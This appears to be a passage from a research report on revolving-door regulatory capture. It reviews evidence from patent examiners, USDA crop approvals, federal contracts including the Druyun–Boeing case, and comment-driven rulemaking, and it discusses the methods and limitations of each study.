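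### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The US Patent and Trademark Office is a better place to look for the effect of future jobs because thousands of its examiners make similar decisions. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them. They then used official lists of licensed patent practitioners, who write applications and argue for them on inventors' behalf, to find which examiners had left and who had hired them. Of more than 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 became practitioners, according to Chicago Booth.

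Nearly all the employers were law firms, even though the patents belonged to their clients. The office's letters prominently name both the law firm and the examiner. The cover sheet of its reply to Google's 1998 application for PageRank, a method of ranking web pages, named the law firm Harrity & Snyder but not Google. Examiners therefore know which potential employer they are dealing with, and the firm knows which examiner made the decision. Law firms also pay well. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could make as much as $160,000.

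The patent office sends each application to a group of examiners who specialize in a narrow technology, and assigns it within the group more or less at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann rely on Righi and Simcoe's finding that examiners specialize in particular technologies but not in valuable or easy applications. An examiner therefore cannot appear lenient toward a favorite firm just by picking its best applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared each examiner's decisions across firms, and each firm's results across examiners, as in the regression above.

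They found that examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. Examiners granted 63 percent of all applications on average. The researchers then tested whether examiners were also lenient toward other firms they might have joined. Because most people care where they work, the researchers used the location of each examiner's eventual job to guess which firms those were, and excluded the firm that hired the examiner.

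| Law firm | Extra applications granted (percentage points) | Fewer later citations per patent |
|---|---|---|
| Later hired the examiner | 8.5 to 11.9 | 21% to 27% |
| In the same ZIP code as the later employer | 4.2 to 7.5 | 6% to 8% |
| Elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 | 6% to 11% |

The right-hand column tests whether the extra grants were deserved. Patents usually cite the earlier patents they build on, so researchers use citation counts as a rough measure of quality. If a firm had sent its future employee better applications, the resulting patents should have received at least as many citations as others. They received about a quarter fewer, which suggests that the examiner approved weaker applications. The figures for nearby firms are less certain, and those for firms in the same ZIP code could be due to chance.

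The patents were also broader. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their claims, the statements that define what a patent covers, by adding qualifying words. The shortest independent claim grew by about 65 words on average, but by 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann put less weight on this result because errors in the claim text affected their data.

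An examiner may also like a particular firm for reasons unrelated to a job offer, approve more of its applications and later choose to work there. Job market conditions help distinguish this from favor trading. Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad ones such as 2009. The extra leniency toward future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Liking for a firm should not vary with the economy, although the examiners who leave in booms may differ from those who leave in recessions.

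Only examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, and they also tended to take jobs in those areas. Examiners who stayed presumably had fond memories of their universities too, so the prospect of a job nearby seems to have mattered more than loyalty.

Together, these tests are stronger evidence of leniency toward future employers than the FCC votes are for or against it. They do not show explicit bargains. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that examiners would produce the same pattern if they just avoided annoying people they will soon ask for a job. The study also does not show that banning such jobs would benefit the office. Apart from their dealings with future and prospective employers, the examiners who left did good work, and the patents they granted received about 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' did. Emery and Faccio describe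 similarly mixed results in Kempf's study of 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, but leniency toward a particular bank raised an analyst's chance of a job there.

The office's procedures also show that the official who signs a decision may not be the one who made it. The law requires a supervisor to review every application, but supervisors are busy and have output targets, so their approval is mostly a "rubber stamp". A researcher who linked patents to supervisors would have studied the wrong people. A similar error is likely at the FCC, where commissioners' names are on decisions that their staff largely made.

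Most patent examiners come straight from university, so the study provides little evidence about insiders who come from a regulated company, bring its habits and may own its shares.

### Genetically engineered crops

Katic studied movement in both directions between industry and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), whose Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) decides whether companies may plant genetically engineered crops in field trials. Like the testing of AI models, this work involves a few companies and technical judgments about risk. APHIS eventually approved about 96 percent of the applications, so Katic measured how long each approval took, from 0 to 452 days. Delays are expensive because patents last only 20 years. Hiatt and Park estimate that a day of delay can cost Monsanto, the largest applicant, up to $2 million.

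The data cover 4,603 applications from 20 companies between 1998 and 2006. Katic traced the careers of 252 senior USDA officials from 1995 to 2010 and found three who had come from one of these companies and four who later joined one. Approvals were about 2.5 days faster for a company while one of its former employees held a senior post, and about 7 days faster while an official who would later join the company was in office. Approvals were no faster after such officials joined the company. Katic concludes that companies gained from the officials' influence inside the department rather than from their expertise, which should have kept helping after they joined. At Hiatt and Park's maximum cost, the two gains would be worth $5 million and $14 million per crop.

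Companies that had previously waited longer for approval were more likely to form ties, so Katic applies a statistical correction. The 7-day effect appears only after this correction, which assumes that a company's past delays are related to its current approval times only through its ties. That assumption is doubtful because poor paperwork could slow both past and present applications, and companies often speed up without help after an unusually slow spell.

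The sample of 4,603 applications is also much less informative than its size makes it look, because Monsanto submitted 78 percent of them. Monsanto's tie through a former employee lasted from 2001 to 2004, while Ann Veneman was Secretary of Agriculture. Katic counts her as a former executive of a company Monsanto had acquired. Anything else that sped up Monsanto's approvals in those years would look like an effect of the tie. Katic controls for the president's party and the number of pending applications, but not for other changes from year to year. Katic also found results consistent with the main ones when analyzing Monsanto and the other companies separately, but each group has even fewer ties than the full sample.

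The study also does not link applications to the people who reviewed them. Only one of the seven connected officials worked at APHIS, and most held higher posts elsewhere in the department. Five were lawyers, and none had a degree related to agriculture or biotechnology. The officials may have put pressure on the reviewers, or told companies how to prepare a file that would move quickly. The approval times do not show which happened, so a researcher would need the reviewers' names and the drafts of their assessments.

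*Caught in the Revolving Door* (Katic and Kim, 2024), the published article that grew out of this work, examines only officials who became lobbyists. Companies got faster approvals just before a regulator joined them as an in-house lobbyist, but approvals were no faster afterward. This supports the favor-trading explanation for officials leaving government. The estimate for industry insiders entering government rests on the dissertation, which studied three officials.

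Even if the gain of 2.5 days is real, it would not show that an insider had weakened safety review, because a reviewer might finish sooner either by skipping a check or because the application was complete. Tabakovic and Wollmann used later citations to judge whether examiners had approved weak patents. A similar test for field trials would need a record of what happened after planting, such as engineered plants spreading beyond their plots, but Katic's data stop at the date of approval.

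## Government contracts

Federal contracts leave a fuller public record than other favors an official can do for a company, such as a vote or a permit. USASpending.gov shows who signed each contract, when, for how much and under what kind of pricing, along with later changes to the price. It usually also shows how many companies made an offer. These records include AI companies that sell to the government.

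Studies use four main outcomes. Each can rise for innocent reasons.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Innocent reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an award | Share of years in which an agency signs at least one contract with the company | The company bids more often, or the agency needs more of what it sells |
| Awards without competition | Share of contracts for which the agency had only one offer | Only one company makes the product |
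| Renegotiation rate | Share of contracts whose price goes up after signing | The agency asks for extra work |
| Price growth | Total increases divided by the initial price | Materials or wages become more expensive |

Some contract records omit the number of offers. Emery and Faccio entered one offer in those cases and flagged the contracts. A study that ignored such flags would count some open competitions as closed.

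### Former officials in top company posts

Emery and Faccio's study is the broadest on contracts, though it concerns people who left government. They used BoardEx career records for 420,153 directors, executives and other senior people at 12,869 American companies to identify those who had worked for any of 187 federal agencies. In an average year between 2000 and 2018, about 52 percent of the companies had at least one former official in a top post. About 18 percent had one who had joined within two years of leaving an agency, and the median gap for these recent leavers was about five weeks. Companies appointed 10 to 29 percent more recent leavers from an agency in the year after a large increase in its binding rules, which suggests that they hired them partly for their experience there.

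The main test follows one company's dealings with one agency, year by year, before and after a former official of that agency joins the company:

Y = β₋₂D₋₂ + β₋₁D₋₁ + β₀D₀ + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + β₃D₃ + company-agency effect + agency-industry-year effect + company-year effect + e.

Y is 1 if the agency signs a contract with the company that year and 0 if not. Each D is 1 in a single year relative to the appointment, except D₃, which covers the third year and all later ones. Each β is the difference between the chance of a contract and its level three or more years before the appointment. As in the patent regression, the effects at the end account for ordinary differences, such as a company that has always sold to the Navy, a year in which the Navy buys more from every shipbuilder, or a year in which a company sells more to all its customers. Contracts should rise before the official joins if officials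 trade favors for jobs, and afterward if companies hire them for their expertise.

In an October 2021 draft, Emery and Faccio ran the same kind of test on fines from 41 agencies, using Violation Tracker, but the published article has no test of fines. The table gives the draft's results for fines beside the published results for contracts, in percentage points. On average, an agency signed a contract with a given company in 2.75 percent of years and fined it in 0.11 percent.

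| Year relative to the appointment | Change in chance of a contract | Standard error | Change in chance of a fine | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | +1.08 | 1.02 | +0.08 | 0.47 |
| One year before | +2.06 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 0.48 |
| Year of appointment | +1.53 | 1.01 | +1.84 | 0.58 |
| One year after | +2.25 | 1.09 | +0.47 | 0.50 |
| Two years after | +2.40 | 1.11 | +0.44 | 0.48 |
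| Three or more years after | +2.04 | 0.99 | +0.63 | 0.40 |

Agencies did not go easier on companies that were about to hire their staff. Fines were at their usual level in the two years before the move and jumped in the year it happened. On average, they then fell back to roughly normal and rose again, by 1.6 points, in the second year after the former official left the company. Emery and Faccio read the jump as support for Che's idea that officials enforce strictly to impress employers. But the same jump would appear if companies hired specialists because an agency had just fined them, and the officials they hired might have had nothing to do with the fines.

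After a company appointed a former official, its likelihood of winning a government contract rose by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points, or 74 to 87 percent of the average likelihood. The gain held in a comparison with similar companies in the same industry that had made no such appointment. Emery and Faccio conclude that companies mostly hire former officials for their knowledge, and they find no systematic sign of favor trading. Consistent with this, companies gained nothing from officials who had left government more than two years earlier, typically 14 years earlier, and whose knowledge was probably out of date.

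The timing fits their conclusion less well. The chance of a contract was already 2.06 points higher in the year before the official arrived, and the further rise after the appointment is smaller than the standard error of either figure. An official's expertise can't have won contracts that the company signed before the official arrived. Emery and Faccio suggest that companies appoint people from an agency when their business with it is growing, or when they expect it to grow. In that case the contracts led to the appointment. In the comparison with similar companies, the early rise shrinks to 1.4 points and is no longer statistically significant, which supports their conclusion. But if former officials had been winning contracts, the contracts should have fallen after they left, and there was no significant fall.

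The "knowledge" explanation also covers personal connections, so a former official who wins contracts by phoning old colleagues would count as evidence for it. The public might see little difference between that and a favor.

The test for favor trading is weak. It looks at presidential appointees who joined a company in the year after a presidential election, since many of them would have expected to lose their posts and had reason to please a future employer. Contracts with those companies did not rise significantly before the appointees joined. But the standard error on the key estimate was 8.9 percentage points, three times the average chance of a contract, so the test could have missed a very large favor. The 2021 draft applied the test to everyone who moved in the year after an election. For this group, contracts were 2.4 percentage points more likely in the year before the move than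 for people who moved at other times, and fines were somewhat lower. Even the published result therefore does not rule out favors by a minority of officials, and most of the people in the sample probably had no large favors to give.

### What the government pays after signing

Taxpayers can lose money when companies appoint former officials, even if nobody in government does a favor. In the published article, Emery and Faccio found that a contract was 1.24 percentage points more likely to rise in price later if the company had a recent former official of the agency in a top post when it signed. That roughly doubles the average rate of 1.16 percent. The increases were also larger, by about 24 percent of the average.

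The effect appeared in fixed-price contracts, which agencies tend to use for simple work. Emery and Faccio found no clear effect in cost-plus contracts, which pay the contractor's costs plus a fee and suit complicated projects. The increase in renegotiation therefore does not seem to come just from companies hiring former officials for harder work. In their 2025 summary for ProMarket, Emery and Faccio point out that a company can bid low to win a contract and ask for more money later, and that someone who knows the agency's procedures and decision-makers would be very useful for this. Their data do not show whether the original bids were unusually low.

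They estimate the cost as follows. Companies without a recent former official renegotiated 0.86 percent of their contracts, for an average increase of 188 percent of the initial price. For companies with one, the figures were 2.10 percent and 238 percent. The extra cost per dollar of initial value is

2.10% × 238% − 0.86% × 188% = 3.38%.

Companies with recent former officials signed contracts worth $813 billion between 2000 and 2018. 3.38 percent of that is $27.5 billion, or about $1.4 billion a year.

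This figure is probably too high. The calculation applies the average percentage increase to every dollar, but in the same regressions the percentage increase falls steeply with contract size. A $10,000 contract can easily triple in price, while a $1 billion contract rarely does, and large contracts account for most of the money. Large contracts do change price more often, which offsets part of the error.

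The direction of the effect is also less certain than the published article suggests. In the 2021 draft, Emery and Faccio found that contracts signed the year after an appointment were 0.5 points less likely to rise in price, and concluded that companies delivered better after hiring former officials. The draft counted only appointments made the year before signing, included people who had left government up to three years earlier, and covered only agencies that regulated the company's industry. The published version counts any recent former official in a top post at the time of signing, which seems the better measure. Still, the estimated cost to taxpayers depends heavily on these choices.

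### Winning more contracts without favors

A company that understands what an agency needs will win more of the agency's contracts, whether or not it has friends there. Award data list the winner and the number of offers but not the losing bids, so they do not show how often a company bid. Suppose a company bids on 20 contracts a year and wins 3 (15 percent). It then hires a former official who knows which contracts suit it and how to write a proposal, and it begins bidding on 30 a year and winning 6 (20 percent). Its awards have doubled, though every official who judged the bids may have been fair.

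Researchers can learn more from an event that changes the value of a company's political ties but not its skill. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) uses the 1994 elections, when control of both houses of Congress passed from the Democrats to the Republicans. Afterward, companies whose directors had ties to the Republicans received significantly more in contracts, and those with ties to the Democrats received significantly less. The elections did not change the directors' skill at preparing bids, so expertise alone is a poor explanation. The result held after controlling for industry, which makes it less likely that the government was just buying different things under the new majority. But these were ties to a party, and Congress does not usually choose contractors, so the study does not show which officials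 changed their decisions or why.

*Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (Schoenherr, 2019) comes closer to the question of insiders entering government. It examines South Korea after the election of a president who had been an executive at Hyundai's construction company. The president's former colleagues and fellow alumni became heads of many state-owned companies. Private companies whose chief executives belonged to the same networks then won more public contracts, worth an extra 3 percent of their assets a year. The extra contracts came from the state companies whose new heads were in the same network as the private company's chief executive.

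*Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts*, a study of Ecuador, reports that when a company's owner, or the owner's sibling, took a public job for the first time, the company's chance of winning a contract in a given year rose by 2.8 percentage points, from 20 percent. The effect was largest where officials had the most discretion, and there was no sizable effect on contracts that the government awarded by lottery. The lottery result makes it unlikely that connected companies had simply started to seek more public work. But it does not show whether they gained through favors or skill, because neither helps a company win a lottery.

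Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov (2024) compared defense contracts across countries in *Political Connections and Government Contracting* and found that companies received contracts about 40 percent larger when their managers included former military staff from the country awarding the contract. The effect was stronger for high-ranking staff, but this does not show whether it came from influence or knowledge, because a general has more influence than a captain and also knows more about what an army needs.

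### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 100,660 senior officials and acquisition officials (the people who manage purchases) who left the Defense Department between 2014 and 2019. It found 1,718 of them, or 1.7 percent, working for 14 major contractors in 2019. The rate among all other staff and troops who left was 2.5 percent. According to Military.com's *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021), 1,616 of the 1,718 had been acquisition officials, and the other 102 were generals, admirals or senior civilians.

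An earlier count covered 52 contractors, which employed 2,435 such officials in 2006. From a sample, GAO estimated that at least 422 of them could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had handled for the government. Traded favors would be easiest to suspect in this last group, and the headline totals don't show how small it is. Neither count includes executives who moved into the Pentagon.

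The best documented case of a traded favor is that of Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's top career procurement officer until she retired in 2002. In 2000 she asked Boeing to employ her daughter and her daughter's boyfriend, and Boeing hired both. In October 2002, while she was negotiating with Boeing over the lease of 100 tanker aircraft, she secretly met a Boeing executive to discuss a job for herself. She started at Boeing in January 2003 as a deputy general manager for missile defense, according to Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*.

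When she first pleaded guilty, in April 2004, she said she had always acted in the country's interest. After a lie detector test, she admitted that Boeing's help had influenced her decisions. Boeing later paid $615 million to settle this matter and separate claims that it had misused competitors' information (Department of Justice, *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, 2006).

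Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004) lists the favors she admitted, and the table adds how each would probably have looked in award data.

| Year | Favor to Boeing | Probable trace in award data |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | A payment of about $412 million in a dispute over C-17 aircraft | A price increase on an existing contract |
| 2001 | The contract to modernize the electronics of C-130 aircraft | A competitive award with four offers |
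| 2002 | A lenient settlement over NATO radar aircraft | A price change on an existing contract |
| 2002 | An inflated price for the tanker lease, and a rival's pricing data | None, because the government canceled the lease |

Accounts of the NATO deal differ. According to Government Executive, Boeing paid a $100 million settlement that Druyun later called too low. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*, the price was $100 million higher than she thought the work was worth. If Boeing did pay too small a settlement, the data might show the government recovering money, which would look like toughness.

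A check for competition alone would not have revealed bias in the C-130 award; the evidence came from staff notes, emails and testimony. GAO's *Lockheed Martin Aeronautics Company* (2005) describes how Druyun pressed the evaluators to rate Boeing higher and its rivals lower. The Air Force then reopened talks so that Boeing could fix a problem in its cost proposal, but did not tell the other bidders about similar problems in theirs. According to Gordon's *Air Force Procurement* (2005), the cost team lowered Boeing's evaluated price and raised Lockheed's after another briefing with Druyun.

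Gordon also describes a contract for a small bomb. Lockheed was strong at hitting moving targets, an area where Boeing was weak. In May 2002, while Druyun was in effect running the purchase, the Air Force dropped most of the requirements for moving targets, and Boeing won. The Air Force later moved to add them back to Boeing's contract without competition. To a researcher, this would have looked like an ordinary competition followed by extra work for the winner.

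Emery and Faccio mention Druyun as an example of favor trading, but their tests would probably have missed her. Boeing sells to the Air Force every year, so its chance of getting at least one contract cannot rise. She joined Boeing in 2003, which puts the C-17 payment of 2000 in the baseline period, where it would make later favors look smaller. As a career official, she falls outside the test on presidential appointees. Part of her reward was jobs for her daughter and future son-in-law, which records of officials' careers would not include. The renegotiation test would also treat the prices she raised in office as normal for a company without a former official, unless Boeing already had another former Air Force official.

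Bad paperwork alone would not have identified Druyun's favors to Boeing either. Lopez (2005), in *Inspector General investigates eight Air Force contracts*, reported that Defense Department staff reviewed 407 contracts she had controlled or influenced and referred eight more for investigation. Investigators later criticized a contract she awarded in 1999 to Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main rival. She had not properly documented how she made that award, according to POGO's *Druyun's Impact Wider Than Previously Thought*.

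GAO could not determine which of the four companies should have won the C-130 contract, even with her confession and three days of testimony. One reason was that the contracting officer had told the evaluators to delete parts of the record.

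## Rules and the comments that shape them

An agency writing a rule must keep a fuller record than the Air Force kept of the C-130 contract. It publishes a draft, accepts written comments from anyone, and then publishes the final text, so researchers can compare the two versions and see which commenters got the changes they asked for.

### From proposal to final text

Congress often sets a goal in a statute and leaves an agency to write the binding details. In 2023, agencies finalized over 3,000 rules, while only about 30 bills became law (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024, *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*).

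The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the steps for making a federal rule. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments. It must consider them before it issues the final rule, which includes a preamble explaining the agency's choices. Opponents can then sue, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency arbitrarily disregarded the record. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, also reviews rules with an expected economic impact of at least $100 million, once before the proposal and again before the final text.

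Twice a year the government publishes the Unified Agenda, which lists rules in preparation with the timetable and the official in charge for each. The 2026 edition has 3,954 entries, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*.

Lobbying continues after the comment period closes. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review. Rules were more likely to change there when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe organized interests filing huge comments that seem meant for "packing the record" before a lawsuit rather than changing the rule's text. A researcher who treated such a comment as a list of requests might score it as a failure even if it later helped win the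 case.

### Scoring the outcome

Researchers have several ways to turn a finished rule into a number.

| Score | How researchers get it | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Readers judge whether the final text moved the way a commenter wanted | The agency proposed a harsh rule so that it could give ground |
| Requests granted | Readers list each request and mark whether the agency met it | Several trivial wins outweigh one serious loss |
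| Shared text | Software counts phrases found in the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal | The agency quoted the comment in order to reject it |
| Time taken | Months from the rule's first listing to its completion | The agency was short of staff |
| Share prices | Abnormal returns in the minutes after a release | Investors had foreseen the change |

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006), the best-known study of direction, analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

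Libgober and Carpenter (2018), in *Lobbying with Lawyers*, point out that Yackee and Yackee did not score the proposal itself, which may have been tilted against business from the start. Suppose an agency wants to cap a pollutant at 50 tons. It proposes 40, expecting companies to ask for 60 and environmental groups to ask for 30, and settles on 50. Readers would record a win for business, although the agency got the cap it wanted. An industry insider running the agency could produce the opposite error by proposing 60 at the outset. The companies would have nothing to ask for, and the score would show no influence.

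Counting granted requests shows in more detail who loses. Judge-Lord read a random sample of 182 rulemakings for *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* and found that tribal governments and community groups from polluted areas were among the commenters least likely to get the substantive changes they asked for. Substantive change was more likely when public interest law organizations raised environmental justice concerns.

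Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied individual obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report. They used software, including a language model, to extract obligations from 36 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and match them with 70,075 comments. Of the 12,243 obligations in the proposals, the EPA revised 69.0 percent of those that at least five commenters had addressed, against 51.5 percent of the rest. Heavily contested rules changed more overall, but within a single rulemaking the difference between the two groups of obligations was smaller and could be due to chance.

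Fan and Yao also found that most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Agencies rewrite their drafts for many reasons, so a commenter who objected to a provision picked at random would see it change about half the time. Some of those changes only improve the wording. Fan and Yao's software could not reliably distinguish new wording from new requirements when they checked it against human readers.

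### Comments on the Dodd-Frank rules

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, called for 398 rulemakings. The stakes were high enough that one law firm billed about $100,000 for a 17-page comment letter, according to a newspaper report that Libgober and Carpenter quote.

Carpenter and colleagues collected all 264,709 comments on 239 of these rulemaking files, from seven financial agencies, between July 2010 and July 2018. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organizations whose wealth they could look up. They scored each comment by counting the words in phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Phrases that long rarely match by chance.

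Wealth affected which organizations commented on rules. About 12 percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of nonprofits outside banking. Among the banks and listed companies that commented, the final rules included more wording from the richer ones.

Expertise seems to account for much of the link between wealth and success. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the comment's words appearing in the final rule, and every ten technical terms with about one more. For listed companies, campaign donations and spending on lobbyists explained little of the link. A connected firm may therefore do well under an insider because it can afford good lawyers, in which case it would have done well under any other official too.

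The highest-scoring comments seem to have influenced the rules. In one, the US Chamber of Commerce, Verizon and others sent the SEC a marked-up draft of its whistleblower rule, and the agency adopted several of their edits. In another, the advocacy group Occupy the SEC asked the agency to extend a restriction on banks' investments to those of their top employees, and the agency did.

But the score counts the preamble as well as the binding text. A preamble may quote a comment at length and then explain why the agency disagrees, which would count as success. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited and then rejected comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues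 that officials acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court.

Even when a comment and the binding text share wording, that does not show that the comment caused the change. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the agency and the commenter may have copied from the same third source. Both may also have reached the obvious fix for a drafting error, or the commenter may have heard in a meeting what officials planned to write. Access to meetings was very unequal. While the Federal Reserve was writing its rule on debit card fees, its officials met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo but not with a single small bank. Small banks' main association asked for a separate fee schedule for its members but did not get one.

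### Share prices when a rule comes out

Libgober and Carpenter used share prices to find out which commenters gained from the Federal Reserve's rules. In their event study, they took each stock's return over a period of up to an hour after a release and ranked it against the stock's returns over the same minutes on the previous 200 trading days. A rank at the 50th percentile means the return was typical.

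One release shows why the periods had to be so short. At noon on September 23, 2016, the Federal Reserve proposed limits on the physical commodities that financial companies could own. Goldman Sachs, which held many, lost more than $1 billion in market value within five minutes, a worse result than in the same five minutes on any comparison day. The value of MetLife, an insurer the proposal did not cover, did not move unusually that hour. Goldman's value moved by about $1 billion on an average day, so daily prices would have hidden the reaction.

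Libgober and Carpenter's sample covers 50 proposals and 34 final rules. After a release, companies that commented had returns at the 55th to 62nd percentile. When a final rule came out, their returns ranked about 5 to 7 percentile points higher than those of companies that had not commented. The estimated total gain linked to commenting was $3.2 billion to $7 billion. Foreign banks that commented did not gain.

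Share prices react only to the part of a final rule that investors did not expect. The estimated gains therefore probably understate what the changes were worth, as with nominations that investors expected.

A more serious problem is that commenters' shares also did unusually well when the proposals came out, before companies could have commented on them. In a test with randomly chosen times and companies, this gain was much larger than chance would produce, while the gain at the final stage was less remarkable. Libgober and Carpenter note that the test understates the final gain because it ignores losses among companies that did not comment. They offer one possible explanation in which comments have no influence. Agencies often consult companies while drafting, and may later urge those companies to comment. A comment would then be a sign that the company had already given the agency its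 views.

The method also covers only listed companies and rules released during trading hours. Within those limits, a researcher could use it to study insiders by testing whether connected commenters gain more than others when a rule comes out.

### Officials who disagree with the president

Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel is Policy*, studied how the person in charge of a rule affects it. They took rules and the officials responsible for them from the Unified Agenda and looked up the officials' party in voter registration records. They call officials aligned if they belong to the president's party and misaligned otherwise. The version of the study they presented in 2025 covered 35,657 rules and 14,848 officials between 1997 and 2023, and they could identify a party for 56 percent of the officials.

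The design allows two useful comparisons. Researchers can follow the same rule under an aligned official and a misaligned one, since a rule that takes years may pass from one to the other. They can also follow the same official before and after an election that leaves the official misaligned with the new president.

| Outcome | Average | Change when all the officials are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an open rule is completed in a given month | 3.8% | +0.35 points |
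| Length of White House review | 71 days | 7 to 14 days shorter |
| Share of comments that oppose the rule | 36% | −3.8 points |
| Chance of a court challenge to a major rule | 25% | −6.8 to −8.7 points |

If the monthly chance of completion were constant, a rise from 3.8 to 4.2 percent would cut the average time to complete a rule from about 26 months to 24. The estimates for court challenges are based on 1,043 rules. A stricter version, which compares rules written by the same team, covers only 439 rules and gives a fall of 27.5 percentage points in the rate of challenges. That is implausibly large, since only 21 percent of those rules were challenged.

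Speed is hard to interpret because aligned officials may work harder or may rush. Feinstein and Wood (2023) found that agencies whose political appointees and civil servants are far apart politically take longer over rules and issue fewer and shorter ones, but complete as large a share of their proposals as other agencies. Bednar (2025) identifies another cause of delay. Drawing on a survey of officials, 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings, he argues that many agencies lack the staff to carry out a president's agenda. If an insider's agency issues fewer rules, the researcher needs to check how many rule writers it lost.

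Leaders who want loyal officials also give up some expertise. Bellodi and colleagues found that experience in a rule's subject raised an official's chance of getting the assignment by nearly 7 percentage points, while sharing the president's party raised it by less than 0.05 points. An expert was available for 75 percent of rules, but an expert from the president's party was available for only 57 percent. An agency that refuses all insiders faces a similar tradeoff, because it also excludes some experts.

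### Adding an insider to the design

An election can change whether an official agrees with the president without changing the official's past employment. A study of insiders therefore has to use changes in who leads the agency, or differences in which companies a rule affects.

Researchers can use difference-in-differences to test the effect of an insider's industry tie, counting granted requests instead of enforcement cases. If a former pesticide executive takes over an agency that regulates both pesticides and plastics, researchers would compare the change in the share of pesticide makers' requests that the agency grants with the change for plastics makers.

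With enough requests, researchers could run a regression like the one for patent examiners:

G = rule effect + commenter effect + β × T + e.

G is 1 if the agency granted the request and 0 if not. T is 1 if the commenter is a firm connected to the official in charge. The rule effect accounts for everything that all commenters on a rule have in common, including the president, the topic and the agency head. The commenter effect accounts for companies that write persuasive comments under any leader. β is the extra success that comes with that connection.

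This regression detects favors to one company well, but it often misses an outlook shared across the industry. If five pesticide makers ask for a later deadline and the agency grants it, all five succeed, including the insider's old employer. The request adds nothing to β, whatever the insider's reason. Requests on which companies disagree, such as an exemption that would suit one maker's product, are the most informative.

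Researchers can reduce the problem of tilted proposals by studying rules that an outsider proposed and an insider finished, since the insider could not have written the draft to suit industry. They could compare these with rules that outsiders both proposed and finished. Because agency heads usually change with the president, the comparison rules should ideally come from other agencies that got an outsider after the same election. The insider's effect may fade over time, as SEC reviewers' leniency toward their old firms' clients did, according to Toynbee. As with FCC votes, even a hundred rules under one insider reflect only one person's time in office.

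Studies that apply this design to people arriving from industry are scarce, even in banking and environmental regulation. The closest evidence in banking concerns how examiners apply rules. Chicago Booth's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* traces the leniency of state bank regulators to concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and funding, and finds no support for the revolving door as a cause. That leniency was associated with more bank failures, so it was harmful even without any sign of favors.

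In environmental regulation, researchers have mostly studied commenters rather than officials. Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Neither that study nor Fan and Yao's separates rules by whether an industry insider led the EPA at the time, though both samples would allow it.

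Dwidar and Thomas (2024) included career ties in a study of comments, but only for people who had left government. They collected comments by a national sample of interest groups from 2000 to 2016, recorded which groups employed former agency officials as lobbyists, and used plagiarism software to measure how much of each group's language the final rules copied. To study industry insiders in government, researchers could instead record which officials had once worked for the commenters. Libgober and Carpenter suspect that regulators pay more attention to comments from past or future employers because those employers' concerns seem more important to them, but found this too difficult to measure.

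### Rules that leave no text

An agency head who dislikes a rule can stop work on it before the agency publishes a proposal, which leaves no text to compare, no comments to score and no release for investors to react to. This can make an insider look tough. Suppose an agency under an outsider proposes ten rules and grants 40 percent of industry's requests. An insider drops the four rules that companies most dislike. Companies have only minor complaints about the other six, and the agency grants 20 percent of their requests. The share of requests granted has halved, although the industry is much better off.

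The Unified Agenda includes some of these cases because it records rules that agencies later withdraw. Bellodi and colleagues found that agencies withdrew about 0.9 percent of open rules each month, and that political alignment made no detectable difference to that rate. A researcher could run the same test for insiders, but it would miss ideas that officials dropped before listing them.

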